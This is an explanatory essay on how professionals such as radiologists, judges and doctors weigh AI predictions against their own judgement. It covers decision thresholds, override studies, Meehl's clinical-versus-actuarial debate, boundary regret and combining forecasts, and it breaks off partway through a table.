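# Expert judgement and AI predictions in professional work: when professionals follow a model, when they override it, and what unexplained outputs change

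## How an expert's judgement is compared with a model's prediction

Many professionals now see a model's prediction before they decide. A radiologist gets a cancer score along with the X-ray, a judge gets a risk rating along with the arrest file, and a hurricane forecaster gets a predicted storm track. Researchers study whether the professional or the model is right when they disagree, how much weight the professional gives the prediction, and whether the two together do better than either alone. Social scientists have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s, but most research on experts who see a model's output before deciding is recent.

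*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the German breast screening programme in which the software disagreed with two radiologists. The radiologists independently read a 69-year-old woman's mammogram, and neither found anything suspicious enough to refer. The software gave the image a 10, the top of its scale. Reviewers at a consensus meeting then saw a distortion in the tissue, and laboratory analysis confirmed an invasive cancer.

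So the model was right about her and the experts were wrong. But a score of 10 sent 861 women to the meeting whom neither radiologist had referred, and doctors confirmed cancer in only ten of them. The software also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught. Elsewhere the experts win most of the arguments. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, counted 86 occasions on which five or more radiologists contradicted the software, and the radiologists were right on 76 of them. (That pits the software against a majority of doctors, which is a tougher opponent than the single doctor who usually reads a scan.)

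### Prediction and decision

A prediction concerns how likely the disease is. A decision concerns what to do about it, and depends on costs as well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists, write the rule as follows: act when the odds of disease, p/(1 − p), exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. In terms of probability, act when p is greater than

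cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss).

The decision threshold is the probability above which acting is better than not acting. If one doctor considers a missed cancer 49 times as bad as a needless recall, that doctor's threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If a second doctor considers it 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. When both put a woman's risk at 1.5%, only the second will recall her, though neither has misread the scan.

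Researchers who have only the recorded decisions can easily misread this kind of disagreement. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm on New York bail cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1%. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and been willing to accept it. To tell these apart, the researchers compared lenient judges with stricter ones who heard similar cases. If judges differed only in how much risk they would accept, the stricter ones should have jailed the same people plus the next riskiest. But in the second most lenient fifth of judges, only a third of the extra jailings came from the high-risk group, which was large enough to account for all of them. That points to judges ranking defendants' risk wrongly,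 though they may also care about things the algorithm did not predict, such as violent crime.

Professionals sometimes have more than two actions to choose from. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) offered an MRI scan to some women with a negative mammogram that a different AI tool had scored in the top 6.9%. Of the 559 women who had the scan, 36 had cancer. Ordering another test was a sensible response to the disagreement, and it added evidence that neither the radiologists nor the software had used.

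### Overriding, deferring and giving weight

A professional defers to a model when they adopt its prediction or recommendation as their own decision. For example, a radiologist defers when they recall a woman because the software flagged her. A professional overrides a model when they decide against its prediction or recommendation after seeing it, as when a judge reads a recommendation of cash bail but releases the defendant without requiring cash bail.

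A count of overrides alone doesn't measure a tool's influence, because the expert and the tool would sometimes disagree even if the expert never saw its recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of bail hearings. The judge went against the recommendation in 24.5% of those cases. In the hearings without it, the judge's decisions differed from what the tool would have recommended in 30.1% of cases. The recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about six percentage points, and most of the overrides look like disagreements that would have arisen anyway.

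Automation bias means giving a model's output more weight than its accuracy justifies, as when a doctor drops a well-founded diagnosis because a tool that is wrong half the time contradicts it. Automation neglect means giving the output too little weight, as when a doctor with little else to go on barely raises an estimate of 5% after a tool with an excellent record gives 80%. Agarwal and colleagues use both terms this way, measuring the weight relative to the doctor's own information.

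A single wrong override does not prove neglect. A radiologist who dismissed the flag on the 69-year-old would have been wrong about her, but about one in 86 flags that no human reader shared led to a confirmed cancer. A radiologist could reasonably have given this flag little weight and still have sent her for another look, because missing a cancer can do so much harm.

### The three arms

Studies compare up to three arms: the expert alone, the model alone, and the expert with the model. Comparing experts' results with and without the model shows whether it helps them. A study also needs the model-alone arm to show whether the expert improves on the model's predictions.

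*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the software 73%, and people with the software 69%. Had the software not also been tested alone, the experiment would have shown that it improved people's scores by 14 points, but not that the combination scored four points lower than the software alone. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the software 73%, and the two together 90%. The experiments were all published between January 2020 and June 2023, before current models, so the averages may well have shifted since.

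### What counts as the right answer

All of these scores depend on a reference standard, the answer researchers treat as correct when they score the expert and the model. A biopsy is a good reference standard. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that most conditions that show on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, and that where one exists, doctors order it only for some patients. Their study instead used the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, which they acknowledge is not a literal "ground truth". Scoring against such a panel marks a radiologist wrong for noticing something real that the five overlooked.

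The length of follow-up can matter just as much. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual two human readers with one human reader plus AI, using past mammograms from 45,602 women in London. In both arms, a pair of readers arbitrated disputed cases. The all-human arm found 92.6% of the cancers that screening had detected at the time, but 48.0% once the researchers added the cancers that came to light over 39 months of follow-up.

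The number of mistaken overrides also depends on the standard used. At arbitration, the readers overruled the software on 93 women who turned out to have cancer. Thirteen of these cancers were detected at the original screening, 28 caused symptoms before the next one, and 52 were found at the next round. The readers therefore made 13 wrong overrides if only cancers detected at the original screening count, and 93 if the later ones count too, though some of the later tumours may not have been visible when the readers looked. The larger number also slightly overstates how well the software did. Experts had marked the tumour's location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of these cases the software flagged the right woman but did not locate the tumour correctly.

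The way a standard is built can also favour one side. Lehnen and colleagues report that two radiologists plus the software found 100% of the cancers. The study had no way to count a cancer that all three had missed, so the figure could hardly have been lower.

Using real outcomes as the standard avoids the panel's blind spots, but it makes the comparison depend partly on luck. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) puts it, "A good outcome is not the same as a good decision". A judge who releases a defendant with a 3% risk of fleeing has not necessarily erred if that defendant then flees. Luck mostly averages out over thousands of cases, but any difference between the judge's aims and the model's objective remains.

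### When the decision hides the outcome

Bail decisions are harder to evaluate because court records show whether a released defendant came back to court, but nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, in which the decisions of the people being evaluated determine which outcomes are seen.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the consequence with an example from lending. Suppose a company tests a model on its old loan applications. If a loan officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company can use the repayment record to see which was right, but no such record exists for loans the officer refused and the model would have approved. Old applications can therefore be used to test the model where it is stricter than the officers, but they provide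 almost no evidence where it is more lenient.

Researchers have several ways to estimate missing outcomes, all with limitations. Kleinberg and colleagues used released defendants with similar files to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. This works only if judges saw nothing important in the courtroom that the files leave out. The researchers checked for this partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, since lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the behaviour of those defendants can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment determines whether anyone ever observes a recovery. It scores the model against the actual outcome where that is certain and elsewhere relies on experts'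 guesses about what would have happened, so the evaluation again depends partly on expert judgement.

The German screening study has a milder form of the same problem. Of the 861 women whom only the software had flagged, the consensus meeting recalled 149. The other 712 had no further tests, and the study counted them as free of cancer, which nearly all of them probably were.

A randomised trial solves part of this problem. If 2,000 defendants are divided at random into two groups of 1,000, each group will on average contain the same unknown number who would offend if released. Suppose judges without the tool release 700 people, of whom 100 offend, and judges with the tool also release 700, of whom 80 offend. The judges with the tool must have detained 20 more would-be offenders. Both groups of judges detained 300 people, so those with the tool also detained 20 fewer people who would not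 have offended. That makes 40 fewer errors, however many would-be offenders there were. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that, in general, a trial can measure the difference in error rates between judges with and without the tool, even though neither error rate can be known. They found no significant difference in Dane County. They could calculate only a range for the tool on its own, because it would have released some people whom the judge did not.

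### The older comparison with formulas

The earliest comparison of expert judgement with formal prediction known to Grove and Meehl dates from 1928 (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). The sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted whether 3,000 Illinois parolees would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also declined to give an opinion on many cases, whereas the count covered everyone.

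In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared informal expert judgement with any fixed rule for combining the facts of a case. Meehl found about 20 studies that made this comparison. According to a later account by Grove and Meehl, the statistical method did as well or better in all of them, including one that Meehl had first counted in the clinicians' favour. Meehl accepted that an expert might know of a rare, decisive fact that the formula ignores, which is known as the broken-leg case.

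*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the standard meta-analysis, found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. An earlier count of the same 136 studies, by Grove and Meehl, found that 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly tied and 8 favoured the clinician. It is more accurate to say that formulas seldom do worse than experts and cost less than to say, as people often do, that this literature proves formulas beat experts. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more.

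Three differences may limit how far this carries over to present AI. The methods were mostly simple, such as adding up favourable factors or weighting a few test scores, and a clinician could check the sum by hand. They worked from facts already written down, while a current system may read the scan itself. The comparison was also between the clinician alone and the formula alone, so it left out the clinician who sees the formula's answer before deciding, which is the usual arrangement today.

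### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence on how experts use a model's prediction comes from more varied sources, including theory and controlled experiments. Theory can show when an expert should override a model, given the information available to each, but not how often those conditions occur in hospitals or courts. Controlled experiments can show how a prediction affects people's judgement, because researchers randomly assign who sees it and can deliberately insert wrong predictions. However, participants usually know that no patient will be harmed, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble how people use AI outside the laboratory.

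Records from live services capture real stakes and real overrides, but some outcomes are missing. Weather forecasting largely avoids this problem because forecasters' decisions don't change a hurricane's path, so the same storms can be used to score both the forecasters and the model. This provides about the cleanest evidence available on which is more accurate. The evidence is less clear in architecture and engineering, where a design brief may have many good answers. A comparison can show which design does better on a chosen measure, such as cost or a reviewer's rating, but not whether that measure was the right one.

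Researchers who watch professionals at work can learn why someone ignored a prediction, which accuracy scores don't show, but they see few workplaces and often never find out whether the professional or the model was right. Simulated trials, in which mock jurors judge an invented case, can show whether people blame a doctor more for overriding a model or for following it, though they are weaker evidence of what a real court would do.

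## When an expert's knowledge should change a model's decision

In Paul Meehl's broken-leg case, a table of past Fridays gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that he has a broken leg should lower that figure to almost nothing. But Meehl did not accept that clinicians should override the table just because they feel they have noticed such a fact.

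*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out Meehl's reply to a clinician who insists that a patient is different. Somebody should check how often the clinician was right when making that claim in the past. If the actuarial table did better in those cases, the clinician should follow the table.

An expert who is right about every broken leg can still do worse than the table overall. Suppose the table predicts that the professor will go to the cinema on each of 100 Fridays and is right on 90. An expert overrides it on ten of them, twice because of a broken leg and eight times because the professor looked tired. The professor stays in on both broken-leg Fridays but goes out on seven of the other eight. The expert is right on three of the ten Fridays, where the table would have been right on seven, so the total falls from 90 to 86. If both kinds of error matter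 equally, overriding improves on the table only when the table is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks. This table is wrong in a tenth of cases overall, so the expert has to pick cases where it is more than five times as likely to be wrong as usual.

One complaint is that experts see too many "broken legs", meaning exceptional facts that seem to justify overriding a model. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) supports this, concluding from several experiments that people's judgements about when to depart from an algorithm are typically wrong. It also cites child-protection staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so the complaint doesn't hold everywhere.

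*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separately measures two faults: overriding a model too often and overriding it in the wrong cases. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the best use of the available information would be to follow the model on 70. A doctor who follows it on only 40 overrides too often, and one who follows it on 70 may still have followed it on some of the wrong patients. The paper measures each fault as lost reward, so a mistaken override counts for very little if it barely reduces the reward.

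### What an expert can add to a good table

Recht argues that statistical rules beat clinicians almost by definition, given how Meehl set up the contest. Meehl gave the clinician and the formula the same recorded facts and scored both on their average performance. Suppose 200 parolees have identical records and 60 of them reoffend. Any consistent method that uses only the record must give all 200 the same prediction. If the score is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), the best single prediction is the group's rate, 30%. A clinician with the same facts can at best match that prediction's score.

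Recht's argument is about the best possible table, and a real one can be much worse. It may rest on too few cases or leave out useful facts, and its rates go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their value within years. Meehl also limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers, and thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended ones.

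The broken-leg case violates the rule that the expert and the model have the same facts. The broken leg is contextual information, meaning something the expert knows about the case but the model was not given. Adding a column for broken legs to the model's data would remove the expert's advantage on this point.

### How strong a finding has to be

Contextual information should change a decision only if it moves the probability across the decision threshold. This threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. At that probability p, the expected loss from treating, (1 − p) × (loss from a false alarm), equals the expected loss from not treating, p × (loss from a miss).

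*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the formula in reverse, using a person's choices to infer how bad they consider each kind of error. If a man would have a biopsy when his risk of prostate cancer was 20% or more, but not when it was lower, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

*The threshold model revisited* explains the model of the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who put a value on each of four results: treating or not treating a patient who does or doesn't have the disease. The "cost" of a miss here is the difference that treatment would have made to a sick patient. A deadly disease with no effective treatment therefore has a low cost of a miss, and so a high threshold for treating it.

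Suppose a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, so the threshold for treatment is 1/6, or about 17%. The model gives a patient a 10% chance of disease. A doctor who has only this figure should leave the patient untreated.

The doctor then notices something on examination that the model had no access to. How much this finding should change the probability of disease depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the finding is among patients with the disease as among patients without it. The doctor converts the probability to odds and multiplies by the ratio. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 1.5 makes the odds 1.5 to 9, or a probability of 14%, which is still too low to treat. A ratio of 3 makes the odds 3 to 9, or 25%, which is high enough to treat.

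The same calculation can be done with 1,000 patients, each of whom the model gives a 10% chance of having the disease. Of these, 100 have the disease, and 60 of those 100 show the finding.

| | Likelihood ratio 1.5 | Likelihood ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with the finding | 60 | 60 |
| Healthy patients with the finding | 360 | 180 |
| Chance of disease, given the finding | 14% | 25% |
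| Cost of treating everyone with the finding | 360 | 180 |
| Cost of treating none of them | 300 | 300 |

Harm is measured in units of one false alarm, so the 60 missed patients count as 300. With a ratio of 3, acting on the finding reduces harm by 120 units per 1,000 patients. With a ratio of 1.5, acting on it increases harm by 60 units, even though the finding makes disease more likely. The break-even ratio is 1.8, which raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to the threshold of 1:5.

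### Counting the same finding twice

Now suppose the model had already used the finding, which the example so far assumed it had not. Without the finding, the patient would have scored 3.6%. The finding has a ratio of 3, which raises the score to 10%. The doctor notices the same finding, applies the ratio again, gets 25% and treats. But the true figure is still 10%. At that figure, the expected harm is 0.9 of a false alarm from treating and 0.5 from not treating, so overriding the model made the decision worse.

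An expert double counts when they treat the model's prediction and their own reading as separate evidence even though both rest on the same data. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did this.

To avoid the error, the doctor needs the likelihood ratio among patients with the same model score. If the model has already used all the information in the finding, the finding will be equally common among sick and healthy patients who score 10%, and the ratio will be 1. If the model has used part of it, the ratio will usually be between 1 and 3. A doctor working from memory and textbooks is likely to know only the ordinary ratio. The doctor can fairly easily tell that a model given only an X-ray has not used what the patient said that morning, but will find it much harder to tell whether the model has used a faint shadow on the X-ray.

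### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert can have useful contextual information and still predict worse than a model, because the expert may handle the rest of the data badly. Comparing their accuracy therefore can't show whether the expert knows anything the model doesn't. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this additional knowledge.

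Researchers studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple measure of risk based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The score doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine facts, then swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If one patient had gone to a ward and the other had gone home, the swap reversed that. If the doctors had no useful information beyond the nine facts, the swapped decisions would be right about as often as the real ones.

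Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two. Swapping made no difference in the other 956 because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Random swapping matched the doctors' real record less than once in 1,000 attempts.

Yet the doctors were not more accurate than the score. They hospitalised 86% of patients, including 99% of those who later had an adverse outcome. If they had hospitalised everyone with a score above 1, they would have admitted 80% of patients, including 98% of those who had an adverse outcome. A cut-off of 7 gave the highest overall accuracy, 79% against the doctors' 55%, but few hospitals would accept it because it would have sent home 27% of the patients who had an adverse outcome.

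The doctor's decision may have affected the outcome, which is one weakness of the study. The study counted an urgent procedure in hospital as an adverse outcome, and a patient who had been sent home could not have one. Some of the 42 pairs could reflect this difference rather than the doctor's insight. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is small, because a separate specialist usually decided on the procedures and the study also counted discharged patients who had to come back within 30 days. The problem is greater when the expert's whole job is to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which adapts the test to college advisers, treats a positive result as necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers target their help expertly.

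Pairing works with nine simple facts, but no two patients have the same X-ray. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that look the same to a whole class of models. Formally, a set of cases S is indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where X is the data, Y the outcome and α a small number. In other words, within the group no model's output tracks the outcome by more than a trace. If an expert's judgement does track it there, the expert is contributing something that those models are not. That something might be an extra fact, or just a better way of reading the same image. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a later version of this work, points out that only a very broad class of models allows the conclusion that the expert has information missing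 from the data.

The researchers tried this with eight classifiers and three radiologists looking for a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the classifiers performed about equally well. But all eight classifiers gave a positive result on 148 of the X-rays, so their results couldn't separate the patients in that group who had a collapsed lung from those who didn't. The radiologists could partly do so. One of them correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without the condition while still identifying 84.0% of those with it.

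It would be easy to conclude that the radiologist should have the last word on those 148. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. The radiologist therefore cleared 18 healthy patients and wrongly cleared 17 sick ones. Following the radiologist rather than the classifiers would have turned 106 correct answers into 107. If a miss costs five times a false alarm, it would have been a bad mistake. The radiologist did know something that the classifiers did not provide, but among the 35 patients the radiologist cleared, the chance of disease was still 49%, far above a threshold of 1/6. (These radiologists saw only the X-ray. With the patient in front of them they might have done better.)

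### Knowledge that changes no decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, build a measure around this gap between knowing more and deciding better. They call it boundary regret. It is the expected reward lost by keeping the decision based on the model alone after learning what the expert has to report:

boundary regret = V(b) − R(a, b).

Here b is the set of probabilities updated with the expert's report, V(b) is the expected reward of the best action under b, a is the action that looked best on the model's figures alone, and R(a, b) is its expected reward under b.

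In the worked example, based on the model alone, the better choice is not to treat. If the doctor also sees the finding with a ratio of 3, the chance of disease is 25%. The expected harm is then equivalent to 1.25 false alarms without treatment and 0.75 with it, so boundary regret is the difference, 0.5. For the finding with a ratio of 1.5, boundary regret is zero because not treating is still the better choice.

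Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting an expert equals the average boundary regret over everything the expert might report. In the example, the 24% of patients with the stronger finding each have a boundary regret of 0.5, so the average is 0.12 per patient, which matches the saving of 120 per 1,000 found earlier. The proof starts from the fact that the probabilities after the expert's possible reports must average to the model's original probability. In the example, 24% of patients move up to 25% and the rest move down to about 5%, which averages 10%. Sticking to one action therefore has the same average value with or without the report, and any gain has to come from cases where the action changes. An expert whose reports never move the probability across the threshold adds nothing to the decision, however much they improve the prediction. The theorem is a version of an older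 result about the value of information, and a computer has checked the proof.

They then tested the idea on chest X-rays, using one classifier, five radiologists and five conditions. They changed the rewards for correct answers but kept the radiologists' readings the same. Each time, they sent the half of the X-rays with the highest expected boundary regret for a radiologist's opinion. When every correct answer earned one point, the radiologists' input added 0.33 points per X-ray. It added 0.41 when finding disease earned five points and clearing a healthy patient earned one, which puts the threshold at 1/6. It added 0.003 when those rewards were reversed, which puts the threshold at 5/6.

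With the threshold at 5/6, a radiologist's opinion almost never raised the probability far enough to justify acting. Even among the 10% of X-rays on which the radiologist and classifier disagreed most, 97.4% had an estimated boundary regret of zero.

The contrast between the thresholds is more trustworthy than the size of the gains, because the classifier seems to have been weak. With equal rewards, sending a random half of the X-rays to radiologists added an average of 0.20 points per X-ray, so sending all of them would add about 0.40. A gain that large is possible only if the classifier was right at most about 60% of the time. A better classifier would have left the radiologists less to correct. Also, the reference standard was a majority vote of the other radiologists, with no biopsy or later outcome to check it.

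The method can help decide which cases an expert should review when there isn't time for all of them. Suppose a hospital can have a fifth of its X-rays reviewed, and misses are five times as bad as false alarms. If it picked cases as though both errors were equally bad, it would review an entirely different set of X-rays and score 0.89 points per X-ray instead of 0.96. A simpler method, sending experts the cases closest to the threshold, provides much of the benefit. With half the X-rays reviewed, it gained 0.28 points with equal rewards and 0.42 with the threshold at 1/6.

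Boundary regret depends on which actions are possible as well as on the costs. A doctor who can order an MRI has more than one threshold to consider, because a finding too weak to justify treatment might well justify a scan.

### Combining two good forecasters

An expert and a model may each know something the other doesn't, but a fixed rule for combining their probabilities can be less accurate than both of them. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or going with whoever is more confident, will have this problem in some situations, unless it amounts to always following the expert or always following the model. Accuracy here is the share of correct answers. The proof assumes that the expert and the model are both calibrated, meaning that of the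 cases to which either one gives 80%, exactly 80% turn out positive.

A small example, simplified from the proof, shows how that can happen. Take 17 patients:

| Number of patients | Condition | Model's probability | Doctor's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | Sick | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | Sick | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The model and the doctor are both calibrated. The model gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being sick, and 12 of them are. The doctor gives five patients a 40% chance, and two of them are sick. The model alone makes three errors and the doctor alone makes two. Averaging their probabilities leads to three errors, because it gives the three healthy patients a 60% chance of being sick. If we add 17 more patients with the model's and the doctor's probabilities exchanged, the model and the doctor each make five errors over all 34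 patients. Averaging leads to six errors, and so does going with the more confident forecaster.

A forecaster's probability stops being calibrated once the other's is known. In this example, the model's 80% predictions are reliable on average, but when the model says 80% and the doctor says 40%, the patient is always healthy. Neither the model's record nor the doctor's would reveal this alone.

The theorem rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone, but it doesn't imply that combining usually fails. In the experiment on bird pictures that Vaccaro and colleagues included, people with AI scored well above either alone. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions where both kinds of error count equally. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with other ways of scoring the final answer, but note that averaging never does worse than the worse forecaster if the score is the squared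 error of the probability itself. Real experts are often not calibrated, which makes the problem harder.

One safe form of collaboration is for a hospital to follow the doctor except when the model gives exactly 0% or 100%, or to follow the model except when the doctor is certain. With the 34 patients, following the doctor except when the model is certain makes three errors instead of five. This is close to Meehl's broken leg case, where one decisive fact overrides the table. But the certainty has to be justified, and people who feel certain are not always right. Even a calibrated forecaster who gives 95% can be wrong in most of the cases where the other disagrees.

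Combining forecasts can also work if the forecasters' errors are independent. Under that condition, Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem shows that a majority of jurors who are each more likely to be right than wrong outperforms any one of them. A radiologist and a classifier are unlikely to make independent errors when they use the same image.

The more promising approach is to learn from past cases with records of the model's prediction, the expert's judgement and the outcome. In the example, these records would show that a patient is healthy when the two estimates are 80% and 40%, and the errors would fall to zero. The algorithm in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) uses past mistakes in a related way. It issues a recommendation only where people deciding alone have erred so often that advising the opposite can only help. But courts and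 hospitals often lack the necessary records, as when a defendant is jailed and the outcome of release can't be observed.

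## Experiments on how much weight professionals give an accurate prediction

How much weight a professional should give a model's prediction depends partly on which of them is more accurate, and current models are more accurate on many diagnostic tasks. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, compared eight doctors in Poland with five AI systems on 150 simulated primary-care patients. For each patient, the doctor or system asked questions, decided when to stop, and then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

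| | Diagnosis matched the reference | Matched the reference or a listed alternative | Treatment plan rated poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 82.0% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% | 20.7% |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% | 26.3% |

The company that makes Doctorina, a medical product built on language models, ran the comparison. The other four systems are general-purpose models in which the company had no obvious stake, and they also beat the doctors on the strictest measure. The doctors' wrong answers were often close to the correct diagnosis, and when the reference's alternative diagnoses counted as correct, the doctors did better than two of the models. But they rarely caught what the AI systems missed. All five systems got the same eight cases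 wrong, and in seven of those, every doctor who saw the case was wrong too.

In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five expert raters scored most of the leading general models above doctors on 60 cases. Medical Economics (2025) reported on 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic, where the AI's recommendations were better than the doctors' in over 20% of cases. These real visits are harder to compare because the doctors could see the AI's recommendations before they decided.

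This lead is recent. Nkansah and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI did about as well as doctors overall and worse than expert doctors. (Most of those studies had a high risk of bias.)

### Radiologists with and without a model's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford. The experiment had four conditions, in which radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with a model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The clinical history included information such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

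Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so each one worked both with and without the predictions. Of these, 159 read 60 cases each, with a different 15 in each of four conditions. Another 33 each read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they had time to forget the cases. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the predictions and then again with them. The order of the readings had no detectable effect on accuracy.

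Before starting, participants saw 50 example X-rays with the model's output, read about its record, and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought the model was inaccurate.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The model scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Combining the model's predictions with a radiologist's readings in the best possible way would have scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists.

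On average, the radiologists got none of this gain. Seeing the predictions narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the model's by 18.3%, but their probabilities came no closer to the reference standard, and they worked about 4% more slowly. The clinical history, which the model lacked, did reduce their average distance from the reference standard, by 4.0%. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

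On average, the predictions neither improved nor worsened the radiologists' readings, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Predictions improved readings when the model gave a condition a probability near zero, and made them worse when it gave a middling probability. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

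### What went wrong when radiologists combined the two

Extra information should not make a person's decisions worse on average, because anyone who uses it correctly can ignore it when it is useless. The losses on middling predictions therefore suggest mistakes in how the radiologists combined the model's opinion with their own. Agarwal and colleagues described the process with an equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the model's prediction) + d × log(odds from own reading).

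Correct updating treats the prediction like an examination finding and multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, with b as the weight on the model's evidence and d as the weight on the radiologist's own. A radiologist who combines the two correctly has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio for patients about whom they have already formed the same opinion. A radiologist shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, and automation bias if b is larger.

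The researchers estimated the weights using data from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both with and without predictions. They first estimated how likely a condition was, by the panel's standard, for each combination of the radiologist's and the model's probabilities. Then they chose the weights that best explained what the radiologists reported after seeing the model's output. The best-fitting version gave b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

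Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The model then gives a prediction that, after accounting for what the radiologist has seen, is eight times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it. The odds should rise to 8 to 4, a 67% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would reach only 34%.

Predictions made some readings worse because radiologists double-counted information from the X-ray. In the best-fitting version of the equation, they treated the prediction as if it came from a source unrelated to the X-ray they had just read. Automation neglect alone wastes good information but doesn't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way towards the right answer still ends up closer to it.

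Double counting can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 60% chance of disease, and a model predicts 30% from the same image. Among patients whom this radiologist puts at 60%, a prediction of 30% may well be more common in those without the condition, in which case the estimate should fall. A radiologist who double counts raises it instead, treating the 30% as further evidence of disease because it is higher than the usual 10%.

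Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how double counting would affect them, then checked how the radiologists' error had changed. Error here is the distance between the probability they gave and the reference standard.

| Expected effect of double counting | Share of readings | Change in average error when radiologists saw predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate moves the right way, and no further than it should | 25.1% | 9.5 points smaller |
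| Estimate moves the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points larger |
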